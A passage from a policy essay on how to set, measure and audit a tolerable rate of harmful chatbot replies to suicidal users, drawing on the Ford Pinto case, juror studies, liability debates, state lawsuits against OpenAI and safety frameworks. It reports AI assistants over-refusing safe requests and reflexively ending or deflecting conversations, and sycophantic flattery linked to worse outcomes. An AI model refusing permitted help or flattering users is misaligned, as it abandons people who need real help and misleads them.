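A stricter limit on failures for suicidal users may do no more than give them the same protection as everyone else. Suppose a bad reply is 1,000 times as likely to lead to a death when the user has disclosed a plan. A uniform failure rate would then not be neutral between users, because those who had disclosed a plan would face 1,000 times the risk. Giving them the same risk as everyone else would require a failure rate 1,000 times lower, which may be impossible in practice.

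Protecting the people most at risk doesn't always save the most lives, though. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) discusses this tension, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose identified in public health. In the earlier illustration, at most about 245 of the 1,400 users who would die by suicide in a given week would have shown the assistant explicit signs of planning or intent that week, so more than four fifths of the deaths would occur among other users. A stricter limit for users who disclose a plan is fair to them, but a developer that cared only about those users could overlook many others it might have helped.

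The case for stricter limits for minors rests mainly on their limited ability to consent, and adults already accept a duty to protect minors from risks that minors might choose to take. The survey included only adults, so it can't show how minors fare. But younger adults reported more harmful chatbot behaviour than older ones, although they didn't use chatbots more often.

Stricter limits could also backfire if developers met them by handing every user at risk over to a crisis service, because a handover doesn't protect users who ignore it. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank possible replies to someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Those who had not been suicidal in the past year clearly preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human rather than continued conversation, while those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference either way. These preferences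 don't establish which reply is safest.

If the stricter limit covered only users the developer had identified as suicidal or underage, the developer would also have an incentive to identify fewer of them. The limit should therefore cover everyone in those groups, including people the developer's systems missed, and an independent review of a random sample should determine who belongs to them.

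## What publishing a number does to lawsuits and to the assistant

Anything a company writes about the deaths it expects can end up in front of a jury. Suppose a developer writes in an internal document that it can tolerate 70 deaths a year, and a family later sues over a death. The family's lawyers could use the document to argue that the company knew people would die and went ahead anyway. The company's lawyers may therefore advise it never to write such a number, even if its engineers would make better decisions with one.

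Hindsight adds to the problem. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in a case about an escalator's stop button that the injured passenger "presents himself as a person, not a probability". The jury never meets the people who would have been hurt if the button had been harder to find. A jury in a suicide case would likewise learn a great deal about one user but nothing about the users a stricter safeguard might have driven away.

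### The Ford Pinto

Most people who have heard of such a document are thinking of the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a safer fuel tank. The story owes much to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which blamed Ford's delay in improving the car on a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. Academics repeated it too, including MacCoun, who wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (2000) that Ford had used such an analysis to decide against an $11 change to each Pinto.

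The famous memo was about something else. As its heading in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) shows, it concerned fuel leaking when a car rolls over, whereas the Pinto's tank was vulnerable to being hit from behind. Ford prepared the memo in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was considering a rollover rule. The Pinto had already been on sale for about three years. The memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, far more than the number of Pintos:

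- Benefits: 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700, or $49.5 million in total.
- Costs: $11 for each of the 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million.

Viscusi says that Ford took its $200,000 value for a life from typical court awards, while the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, in a 1991 article on the myth of the Pinto case, traced it to NHTSA. Either way, it was much too low, because it mostly reflected lost income rather than what people would pay to avoid a risk of death. The safer design would have passed Ford's test if a death had counted for about $690,000. The US Department of Transportation's 2013 figure of $9.1 million is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices, so the same method would have favoured the safer design if Ford had used a reasonable value for a life.

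The plaintiffs could make their case against Ford without the memo. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) concerned a 1972 crash that killed a Pinto's driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a 21-mile-per-hour impact. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in a collision like this one. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save money.

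The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Viscusi writes that lawyers used the rollover memo in court, but according to Schwartz, the judge refused to admit it in support of punitive damages. The appeal court discussed a different Ford report, exhibit 125, which estimated the savings from delaying fuel-tank improvements. The popular story is therefore wrong about the document, but there was good evidence for its main charge, that Ford put savings ahead of a danger it knew about.

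The trial judge also said that exhibit 125 might provide a rational basis for the $125 million, but did not suggest that the jury had used it. Company lawyers have reason to worry about this because a written figure could increase the penalty as well as help prove fault.

The Pinto wasn't an unusually deadly car overall. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper on the ethics of the case, the car's death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. But in one of Ford's analyses, its death rate in rear-end crashes with fire was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. That comparison is rough, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no rear fuel tank.

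### How mock jurors treat a company that did the sums

Viscusi tested whether juries punish companies for doing the analysis. In a study of 489 people eligible for jury service, participants read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, or $4 million per life. It had kept the old design, and courts had already ordered it to pay $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. A follow-up with 206 people added the last two versions in the table.

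| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $800,000, from court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
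| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued lives most highly faced the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor that jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. Explaining the purpose of the analysis brought the median penalty back to what it would have been without the analysis.

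These results fit the earlier finding that people are outraged when someone weighs a life against money, but they don't show that jurors punish a company for the analysis alone. In the version without an analysis, the company thought any risk would be insignificant. A company that has estimated ten deaths can't say that, and the law often treats knowing about a danger as worse than overlooking it, so some participants may have been punishing the company for what it knew. Participants also read short summaries by themselves, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors.

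In real courts, judges can reduce jury awards, and Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges were less inclined than jurors to demand zero risk. In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fuel-tank fire, after seeing a GM analysis that valued a life at $200,000. A judge later cut this to about $1 billion. Better jury instructions may not help much, because mock jurors in an experiment by Viscusi (2002) were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions for setting punitive damages.

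Companies may respond by stopping the analysis. GM took years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, and the 315-page report it commissioned mentioned no safety studies of the switch. GM had told its staff to avoid words such as "defect". Viscusi thinks this culture was probably a reaction to the earlier verdicts, which is plausible but unproven. Even with GM's count of 13 deaths, an analysis using $9.1 million per life would have put the benefit of a recall at $118 million, more than its estimated cost of $100 million. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

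### Whether a regulator's limit would protect a company

A jury may view a number differently if a regulator chose it. Viscusi's seemingly discouraging $10 million result doesn't settle the question, because the company in that version had only borrowed the regulator's value for a life, and no regulator had approved its design.

Ford fared better in an actual case. A Texas jury awarded punitive damages over a seat-belt part that Ford had kept after weighing costs against injuries, but an appeal court overturned the award because the part was consistent with designs that NHTSA had found acceptable.

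Compliance usually doesn't end a lawsuit, however. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, which many courts follow, meeting a safety regulation is evidence that a product isn't defective but doesn't prove it. *Polishing up the Pinto* gives the example of Firestone tyres that met NHTSA's standards but that the agency still found defective. Texas presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard for the relevant risk, but a plaintiff can still win by showing the standard was inadequate. Makers of medical devices have stronger protection. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a device after a full safety review blocks most state-law claims about its design.

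A limit on an assistant's failure rate would give a developer even less protection than a standard for a car part gives a manufacturer, because a plaintiff would be suing over particular conversations. The developer might show that only one at-risk conversation in 100,000 contained a dangerous reply, but this wouldn't show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent the reply in question. Breaching the limit, however, would be strong evidence against the developer. Unless a legislature changed the rules, publishing a limit would therefore add legal risk for a developer and give it little protection.

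Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies whose analyses follow federal procedures and use the Department of Transportation's value of a life. A company could show the jury that a safety feature had failed the cost-benefit test, but the plaintiff couldn't introduce the analysis separately. This safe harbour would be premature for assistants because, without data on how many deaths a safeguard prevents, a developer could get nearly any answer by choosing its assumptions. A narrower rule seems more reasonable. A developer's decision to measure failures and set a limit would not count as evidence of malice, but families could still sue over the failures.

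### When refusing is the cheapest way to comply

A published limit would also change how developers train the assistant. If it covered only harmful replies, the easiest way to meet it would be to train the assistant to say less, by refusing to discuss suicide, reciting a hotline number or ending the conversation.

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations a week with users at risk and gives a dangerous reply in 2,000 of them. The developer could halve that number by ending a random half of the conversations at the first sign of risk. This would spare 1,000 users a dangerous reply, but it would also cut off 49,000 users who would not have received one. If a dangerous reply were less than 50 times as likely to lead to an injury as being cut off, the change would halve the reported rate but cause more injuries than it prevented.

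In the early 1990s, for example, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass patients, by surgeon and hospital. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that surgeons had responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. The published rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but apparently not well enough to remove the incentive to avoid sicker patients.

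Language models can also learn to refuse too much. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models on 250 safe requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, then a leading open model, refused more than a third. Llama 2 is now old, and few of the requests concerned self-harm. There is less evidence on excessive caution towards suicidal users, because tests that count direct answers or check for a crisis line mostly can't detect it.

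#### What users at risk want

The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests what users would lose under such a policy. Of the 107 participants who considered it very important that an assistant help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said it did so often or almost every time. Participants who reported more help with organising their thoughts were also more likely to say they had delayed acting on an urge.

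Most participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of that group said an AI should not respond that way. These replies were associated with worse outcomes after the conversation. Participants did not object to crisis resources themselves. When they ranked replies to a suicidal disclosure, the overall favourite acknowledged the person and then showed standard resources. They were divided on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

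Referrals alone may achieve little. Participants who had received more suggestions of professional or crisis support were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86, where 1 means no association). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more clearly associated with participants contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). This doesn't prove that the suggestions work, because people with trusted friends may get them more often.

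One participant worried that nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's, if they were admitted to a hospital. A hotline number doesn't address that fear, but an assistant could ask about it and help the user work out whom to call. A developer whose only target was fewer harmful replies would have no reason to train the assistant to do this.

### The dispute over liability

Lawsuits could have the same effect as a badly designed target. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that companies can't prevent every suicide, so making them liable for any conversation later linked to one will lead them to protect themselves. They expect assistants to push crisis lines at people who haven't mentioned suicide, or to end the conversation. They also expect companies to invest less in detecting risk, since a better system would draw them into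 more of these conversations. They cite the precedent of social media companies that restricted discussion of suicide, which Miers and Yeh believe drove people to places with less oversight.

They suggest a liability shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most suits over what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports this suggestion with the law's history. Before Section 230, a court had treated an online service as a publisher because it moderated its forums, which made moderation legally riskier than doing nothing. This resembles Viscusi's complaint that juries punish companies for studying a risk.

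The comparison with Section 230 has an important weakness, because that law mainly protects a company from liability for other people's words, whereas an assistant's replies come from a product the company trained. Miers and Yeh also describe the legal threat too broadly. California's chatbot law, their main example, lets an injured person sue over a violation of its requirements, not over every conversation that preceded a death.

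Miers and Yeh's prediction has had mixed support so far. OpenAI made the kind of investment they expect liability to discourage when it added alerts for parents and trusted contacts after Adam Raine's parents sued. In the API tests by Nepal and colleagues, newer chatbots also repeated referrals less than older ones, even as lawsuits multiplied. But other pressures could explain both changes.

Lawyers for families argue that companies have had too little to fear. Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement and exploit users' vulnerabilities, and sacrificed safety for profit. If so, the company gained from long conversations with dependent users while those users and their families bore the harm. Recommending a hotline more often would not correct that design. The father of the 15-year-old boy in one of Tech Justice Law's October 2026 suits asks why the assistant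 should engage with children at all.

The court in the Pinto case gave a similar reason for punitive damages. Ford had complained that its penalty far exceeded the regulatory maximum, which was $800,000 under federal law for a related series of violations. The court replied that juries needed to impose larger penalties because the regulatory ones were so small, and a company could write off a small award as a cost of doing business. The legal maximum was still low decades later. GM was fined the maximum of $35 million for failing to report the ignition defect, less than a third of the $118 million that Viscusi considers appropriate for 13 deaths.

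Both sides could be right about different kinds of liability. A developer that must pay whenever a user dies after a conversation has a strong incentive to avoid suicidal users. One that must pay for supplying dangerous help, ignoring its own test results or rewarding dependence has an incentive to fix those things. The case for a broad shield from liability is weak, but the case for judging companies by specific failures, and not just by tragic outcomes, is fairly strong. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which filed one of the October suits with Tech Justice Law, says it wants to make companies put consumer safety at the forefront of their economic analysis, but companies will be less willing to do so if that analysis becomes the main evidence against them.

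### How the rate can fall while nobody is safer

A developer can also meet a target without changing a single reply. Take the assistant with 2,000 dangerous replies in 100,000 at-risk conversations a week. Suppose that 60,000 of these conversations contain an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, and that the assistant fails in 600 of them, or 1%. In the other 40,000, the signs are veiled, and it fails in 1,400, or 3.5%. The developer could then report any of these rates:

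| What the developer counts | Dangerous replies | Conversations | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations with a user at risk | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2% |
| Only those with an explicit statement | 600 | 60,000 | 1% |
| Everything a more sensitive classifier flags, including 100,000 harmless conversations | 2,000 | 200,000 | 1% |
| All conversations on the service | 2,000 | 100 million | 0.002% |

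If the developer reported 2% last year and counts only conversations with explicit statements this year, it can announce that it has halved its failure rate, even though every user would have received the same reply under either definition. The 1,400 failures in veiled conversations are no longer counted, and they are probably the ones that most need attention.

A developer can also lower the rate more subtly by changing the classifier's sensitivity in either direction. Raising it adds harmless conversations, in which the assistant has little opportunity to fail, and lowering it removes the veiled conversations, in which the assistant fails most. The developer might have an honest reason for either change, such as reducing missed cases or false alarms, but an outsider who saw only the final percentage couldn't tell whether the change was made for that reason or to lower the rate.

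Counting replies instead of conversations creates another loophole. If the assistant split each reply into two and the number of dangerous replies stayed the same, the rate per reply would halve.

### Measures that would expose each distortion

Publishing the number of at-risk conversations next to the failure rate would reveal most of these changes. In the example, readers would see the number of conversations fall from 100,000 to 60,000 in a year and ask why.

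| Distortion | What to publish with the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Refusing, reciting a number or ending the conversation | The share of at-risk conversations that the assistant ended or answered only with a referral, and clinicians' ratings of how helpful its replies were |
| Narrowing the definition of risk | The number of at-risk conversations under a fixed definition, with last year's data recalculated after any change |
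| Changing the classifier's threshold | Missed cases and false alarms, estimated by independent reviewers from random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations |
| Choosing a flattering denominator | The number of dangerous replies, and the rate per user at risk as well as per user overall |
| Fixing mainly minor failures | Separate counts for each level of severity |

Users' satisfaction would be a poor substitute for the clinicians' ratings. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, nearly three quarters of participants had encountered flattery or excessive agreement from a chatbot, and no other behaviour was more strongly associated with negative outcomes. Participants firmly rejected this behaviour when asked about it, but people don't always recognise flattery while they are enjoying it. A developer that limited dangerous replies and also set a target for user satisfaction might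 correct an assistant's excessive refusals but make it too agreeable.

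## What an accountable target would contain

If a developer promised only to keep harmful replies to suicidal users "rare", nobody could prove that it had broken the promise. A checkable target must specify the event being counted, the denominator, the period and the users covered. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* offers a template for these four: the number of harmful events per period among certain people or conversations that had an opportunity for harm. A target must also state how certain an auditor has to be, how much excessive caution the developer may use to meet the target, and what happens after a breach.

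Here is a specimen. Its numbers are illustrations, not recommendations.

| Element | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Event | A conversation with at least one harmful response, meaning one that encourages suicide, supplies dangerous information or discourages the user from seeking help |
| Denominator | Conversations in the consumer app in which the user explicitly states suicidal intent, including those the developer's systems missed |
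| Limit | 1 in 1,000 |
| Period | Each quarter, and the first week after any new model |
| User groups | Minors and adults separately |
| Confidence | The 95% upper bound must be below the limit |
| Excessive caution | The assistant may end the conversation, or reply with nothing but a referral, in at most 2% of cases |
| Breach | The developer restores the previous model within days and pays for an independent review |

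One in 1,000 is also the level for the top grade in the MLCommons benchmark, though the benchmark counts replies to test prompts. We can't tell whether today's assistants would meet the specimen target, because no developer has published the rate in a random sample of real conversations.

The remedy for a breach matters as much as the limit. Restoring an older model that met the limit is usually better than shutting the assistant down, because a shutdown would cut off people in crisis.

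### Testing the specimen

By the rule of three, an auditor who checks about 3,000 of these conversations and finds no harmful responses can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. An auditor who finds three harmful responses would need a sample of about 7,750 to reach the same conclusion, and one who finds ten would need about 17,000.

The smallest sample is the cheapest, but good developers would often fail. If the true rate were half the limit, 3,000 conversations would contain 1.5 failures on average and none at all only 22% of the time. The developer would fail almost four audits in five. Larger samples distinguish good developers from bad ones much better:

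| True rate per 1,000 | Chance of passing with 3,000 conversations and no failures | With 7,750 and up to three | With 17,000 and up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 46% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 99% | Over 99% |

The target has to specify whether the regulator must prove a breach or the developer must prove compliance, because a sample may prove neither. If the true rate were exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain three failures on average, and chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time. An auditor would therefore need at least seven failures to conclude, at the usual 5% threshold, that the rate was over the limit. One to six failures would be inconclusive. If the regulator had to prove a breach, a developer at twice the limit would avoid a finding of breach about 60% of the time. Requiring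 developers to prove compliance would fail many who were within the limit.

A reasonable rule would be to pass a developer with no failures, find a breach at seven or more, and require a larger sample for anything in between. The plan for that sample must be fixed in advance. A developer exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one audit of 3,000 conversations. If it could commission a new audit every month and publish only the best, it would have a 46% chance of at least one pass within a year.

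Reviewers' mistakes matter a great deal at such low rates. If reviewers wrongly failed one good conversation in 1,000, even a perfect assistant would show about three failures in 3,000 conversations and would fail the audit 95% of the time. A second clinician should therefore confirm each apparent failure.

Setting separate limits for different groups of users requires more auditing. Suppose the target covered five groups instead of two, and the true rate was 0.2 per 1,000 in each. With 3,000 conversations per group, the developer would pass all five audits only 5% of the time. With 7,750 it would pass them all 69% of the time, and with 17,000 over 99% of the time. If two clinicians each spent five minutes on every conversation, the largest version would take about 14,000 hours. Repeating it every quarter would require about 28 full-time clinicians, and more if the conversations were long.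 The largest companies could afford that, but a small one might not be able to.

If 1.2 million users a week each had one conversation of this kind with a large assistant, the 17,000 needed would accumulate in less than three hours.

On the same figures, a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, which the specimen would permit, means 1,200 conversations with a harmful response every week, or about 62,000 a year. If one in 1,000 of those led to a death, about 62 people would die each year. To keep the number of harmful responses from growing with the number of users, a target should cap that number as well as the rate, or tighten the rate as use grows.

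### What the law requires

No current law requires a target like this one, though several contain parts of it.

#### The European Union

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until they judge the remainder acceptable. It doesn't define an acceptable level, and it rarely applies to general-purpose assistants, because the high-risk category covers particular uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most high-risk duties until as late as December 2027.

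Article 55 is more relevant. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the models behind the largest assistants, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents include a death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so a single suicide could be reportable.

Deciding which suicides to report is the hard part. If providers reported every associated death they learned of, most reports might concern people the assistant had not harmed, but providers might report none if the rule covered only deaths they accepted as attributable. A more workable rule would require a provider to report a user's suicide when it learns of the death and finds a response in the user's conversations that meets the target's definition of harmful.

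The Act also requires some providers to monitor their systems after release. But neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse the data, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Incident reports also go to different parts of the EU system, and no one has a duty to combine or publish them, so Europe could collect many reports without anyone calculating a rate.

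#### California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

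The law covers general-purpose assistants only if they meet its definition of a companion chatbot, a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably fall within the definition, because people use them for much more than those purposes, but a company could dispute this. Even if the law applies to them, the annual reports need not include the number of harmful responses or of conversations at risk, so nobody could calculate the specimen's rate from the reports.

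Two other state laws target the developers of the most advanced models but leave out almost all suicides. As Anterola and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If an assistant caused 80 suicides a year in 80 different homes, they would not count as a catastrophe under this definition. The reporting duties in both laws are also limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require public disclosure.

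#### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to take proportionate measures against content that encourages suicide, but it was written for social networks and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, has said some chatbots fall outside the Act, and ministers announced in February 2026 that they would close the gap. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep self-harm material away from children, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Both countries regulate what companies must do to prevent harm, but neither specifies a tolerable failure rate.

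### What the American states are asking courts to decide

Without a number from a legislature or regulator, American courts may have to decide how safe an assistant must be. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten legal claims, and none includes a failure rate. Instead, the state asserts several standards of safety, which would treat such a rate very differently:

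| Standard | What a measured failure rate could show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had to take "all reasonable precautions" | Whether the company was looking for failures, but not whether it could have prevented a particular one |
| ChatGPT had to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect | Little, if consumers expect no harmful suggestions at all |
| The dangers must not outweigh the benefits | How often the danger arises, though not how many deaths follow |
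| OpenAI had to use a safer design if one was reasonably available | Whether another version failed less often |
| Claims about safety must not mislead | Whether the claims were true |

Florida's argument about benefits is the hardest to reconcile with any tolerable rate. The state alleges that ChatGPT's suggestions about self-harm or violence led to several deaths in Florida. It argues that these deaths, together with addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers, outweigh any benefit of having a chatbot available. The argument includes no estimate of how many deaths ChatGPT may have prevented.

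The claim about misleading statements is easier to test. Florida objects to OpenAI's slogan that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and a court has to guess what parents understood by "safe". If OpenAI had claimed a rate below 1 in 1,000, an auditor could check it. A developer might reasonably prefer the vaguer claim because it is harder to check.

Florida is seeking damages, permanent court orders against the practices it describes, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. For illustration, if 17% of the specimen's 1,200 weekly failures involved Americans and 7% of those were Floridians, counting each failure as a violation would give about 740 a year and a maximum penalty of $7.4 million. If the court instead counted each of a million Floridians who had seen a misleading safety claim, the maximum would be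 $10 billion. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT.

The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts but share lawyers and long passages of text, as Bernard and Hendrix report. Their main allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, summarises Arizona's version:

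- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight.
- It hid design features that foster dependence, such as flattery and imitation of human emotion.
- It released a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
- It offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
- It failed to secure its testing environments, and hid the hacking incidents that resulted.

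The eight states want changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections for users, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $50,000 per violation. California also sued in November, alleging that OpenAI developed AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). All of these claims remain allegations.

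According to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has protections for teenagers. No safeguard is perfect, but that would be true whether ChatGPT failed once in a million conversations or once in ten. OpenAI has not specified how often ChatGPT may fail, nor have the states defined "safe".

A settlement could fill the gap faster than new legislation. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A similar agreement with OpenAI could specify a failure rate, an auditor and a penalty, which a court could enforce. It would bind only OpenAI, but Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar measures soon after settling, and OpenAI has told the states that it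 wants industry-wide policies.

### What developers tolerate by their own account

Developers already publish documents that are supposed to define intolerable risk. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Twelve companies then published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

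Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by using practices that other companies already follow.

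Stelling and colleagues graded each framework on whether it contained a commitment, not on whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, and some of the scoring was subjective. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, rather than self-harm, so a company could score 100% without mentioning suicidal users.

Still, several of the weaknesses would matter as much in a self-harm target. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which leaves the company free to do nothing. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

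SaferAI's recommended structure is more useful. A company first states how much harm it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses one measure of danger and another of how well its safeguards work, and commits in advance to the level the safeguards must reach once the danger reaches a given level. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the company pauses. A self-harm version might require a harmful response rate below 1 in 1,000 once more than 100,000 users a week express suicidal intent, and bar the company from releasing a new model until it meets that requirement.

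By July 2026 the position had improved little. Anterola and colleagues found that companies still set thresholds ad hoc and often relied on internal tests that outsiders couldn't check. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a figure. Anthropic had promised to decide on a cyber threshold, but it dropped the category from its February 2026 policy.

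Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard that every company measures the same way, though any company can set a stricter one. This would suit self-harm well, because a company that sets a strict limit on its own may look worse than rivals that publish nothing.

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives developers some reason to keep their written commitments, but also a reason to make them vague. A law that required every large developer to state a numerical target would remove much of the advantage of vagueness.

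### The precedent of social media

Social media companies have published rates of harmful content for years. Since 2018, Meta has estimated "prevalence", the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules, by having people review a random sample of views. For the third quarter of 2019, its reviewers found too little suicide and self-injury content to estimate the rate, so Meta published an upper limit of four views in 10,000. YouTube has published a similar rate for all its rules combined, which was 16 to 18 views in 10,000 in late 2020.

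These reports show that a company can regularly sample a huge service and publish the result, even when the event being measured is rare. Counting views is also better than counting deleted posts, because it gives more weight to posts that more people saw.

Many people can see harmful content even when it makes up a small share of views, just as many can be exposed to an assistant's failures even when few conversations fail. States that sued Meta in 2023 alleged that its reports had misled the public. Meta had reported that less than 0.05% of views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021 were of content that broke its suicide and self-injury rules. In an internal survey from that year, 6.7% of Instagram users said they had seen self-harm content in the past week.

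Both figures could be right. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who looked at about 140 posts in a week would have a 6.7% chance of seeing at least one that broke the rules. The survey may also have included posts that the rules allowed. A developer that published only a rate per message could face the same accusation, so the target should include the share of at-risk users who received a harmful response over a year.

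Outside audits don't necessarily fix this. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures in 2022 and found them fairly stated, but it judged them by Meta's own criteria. An auditor who checks only the arithmetic can't tell whether the company chose a sensible definition of harm.

### Who should set the number

A developer has the best data and could set a limit immediately. But it also profits from a lenient limit and bears little of the harm, so its own limit is better as a starting commitment than as the final standard.

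Clinicians should define what counts as a harmful response, because they can judge whether a reply was dangerous and which failures are worse than others. But knowing how to treat suicidal patients doesn't give them authority to decide how much risk the public should bear for a useful product. People who have been suicidal, and families bereaved by suicide, should have a say in that decision too.

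A legislature has the authority to set the limit, but would probably be bad at choosing it, because the best limit will change as models and measurements improve, and few legislatures could revise a statute every year. Legislators could instead impose a duty to keep reducing harm, require separate protection for minors, and instruct a regulator to set and review the limit after public consultation, much as HSE did for nuclear risk.

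The United States has no obvious regulator to set such a target. The Food and Drug Administration oversees medical products, and general-purpose assistants aren't built or sold as such. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims but doesn't normally set clinical standards. That leaves much of the decision to state courts. By mid-October, judges in nine states were set to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI, and the attorneys general want local juries to decide theirs. Those juries could easily disagree about what is safe enough. They would also see the cases the states chose, rather than a random sample of conversations.

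It seems best for the legislature to impose the duty, a regulator to set the limit, clinicians to define the failures, and an independent auditor to measure them. Until a regulator exists, large developers could agree on a provisional limit and pay for a common audit. This would be much weaker than law, but it would produce comparable figures.

### Checking the number without exposing private conversations

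People tell assistants things they haven't told anyone else, and some would stop if they thought strangers might read them. An audit that drove suicidal users away from the assistant could do more harm than the failures it found.

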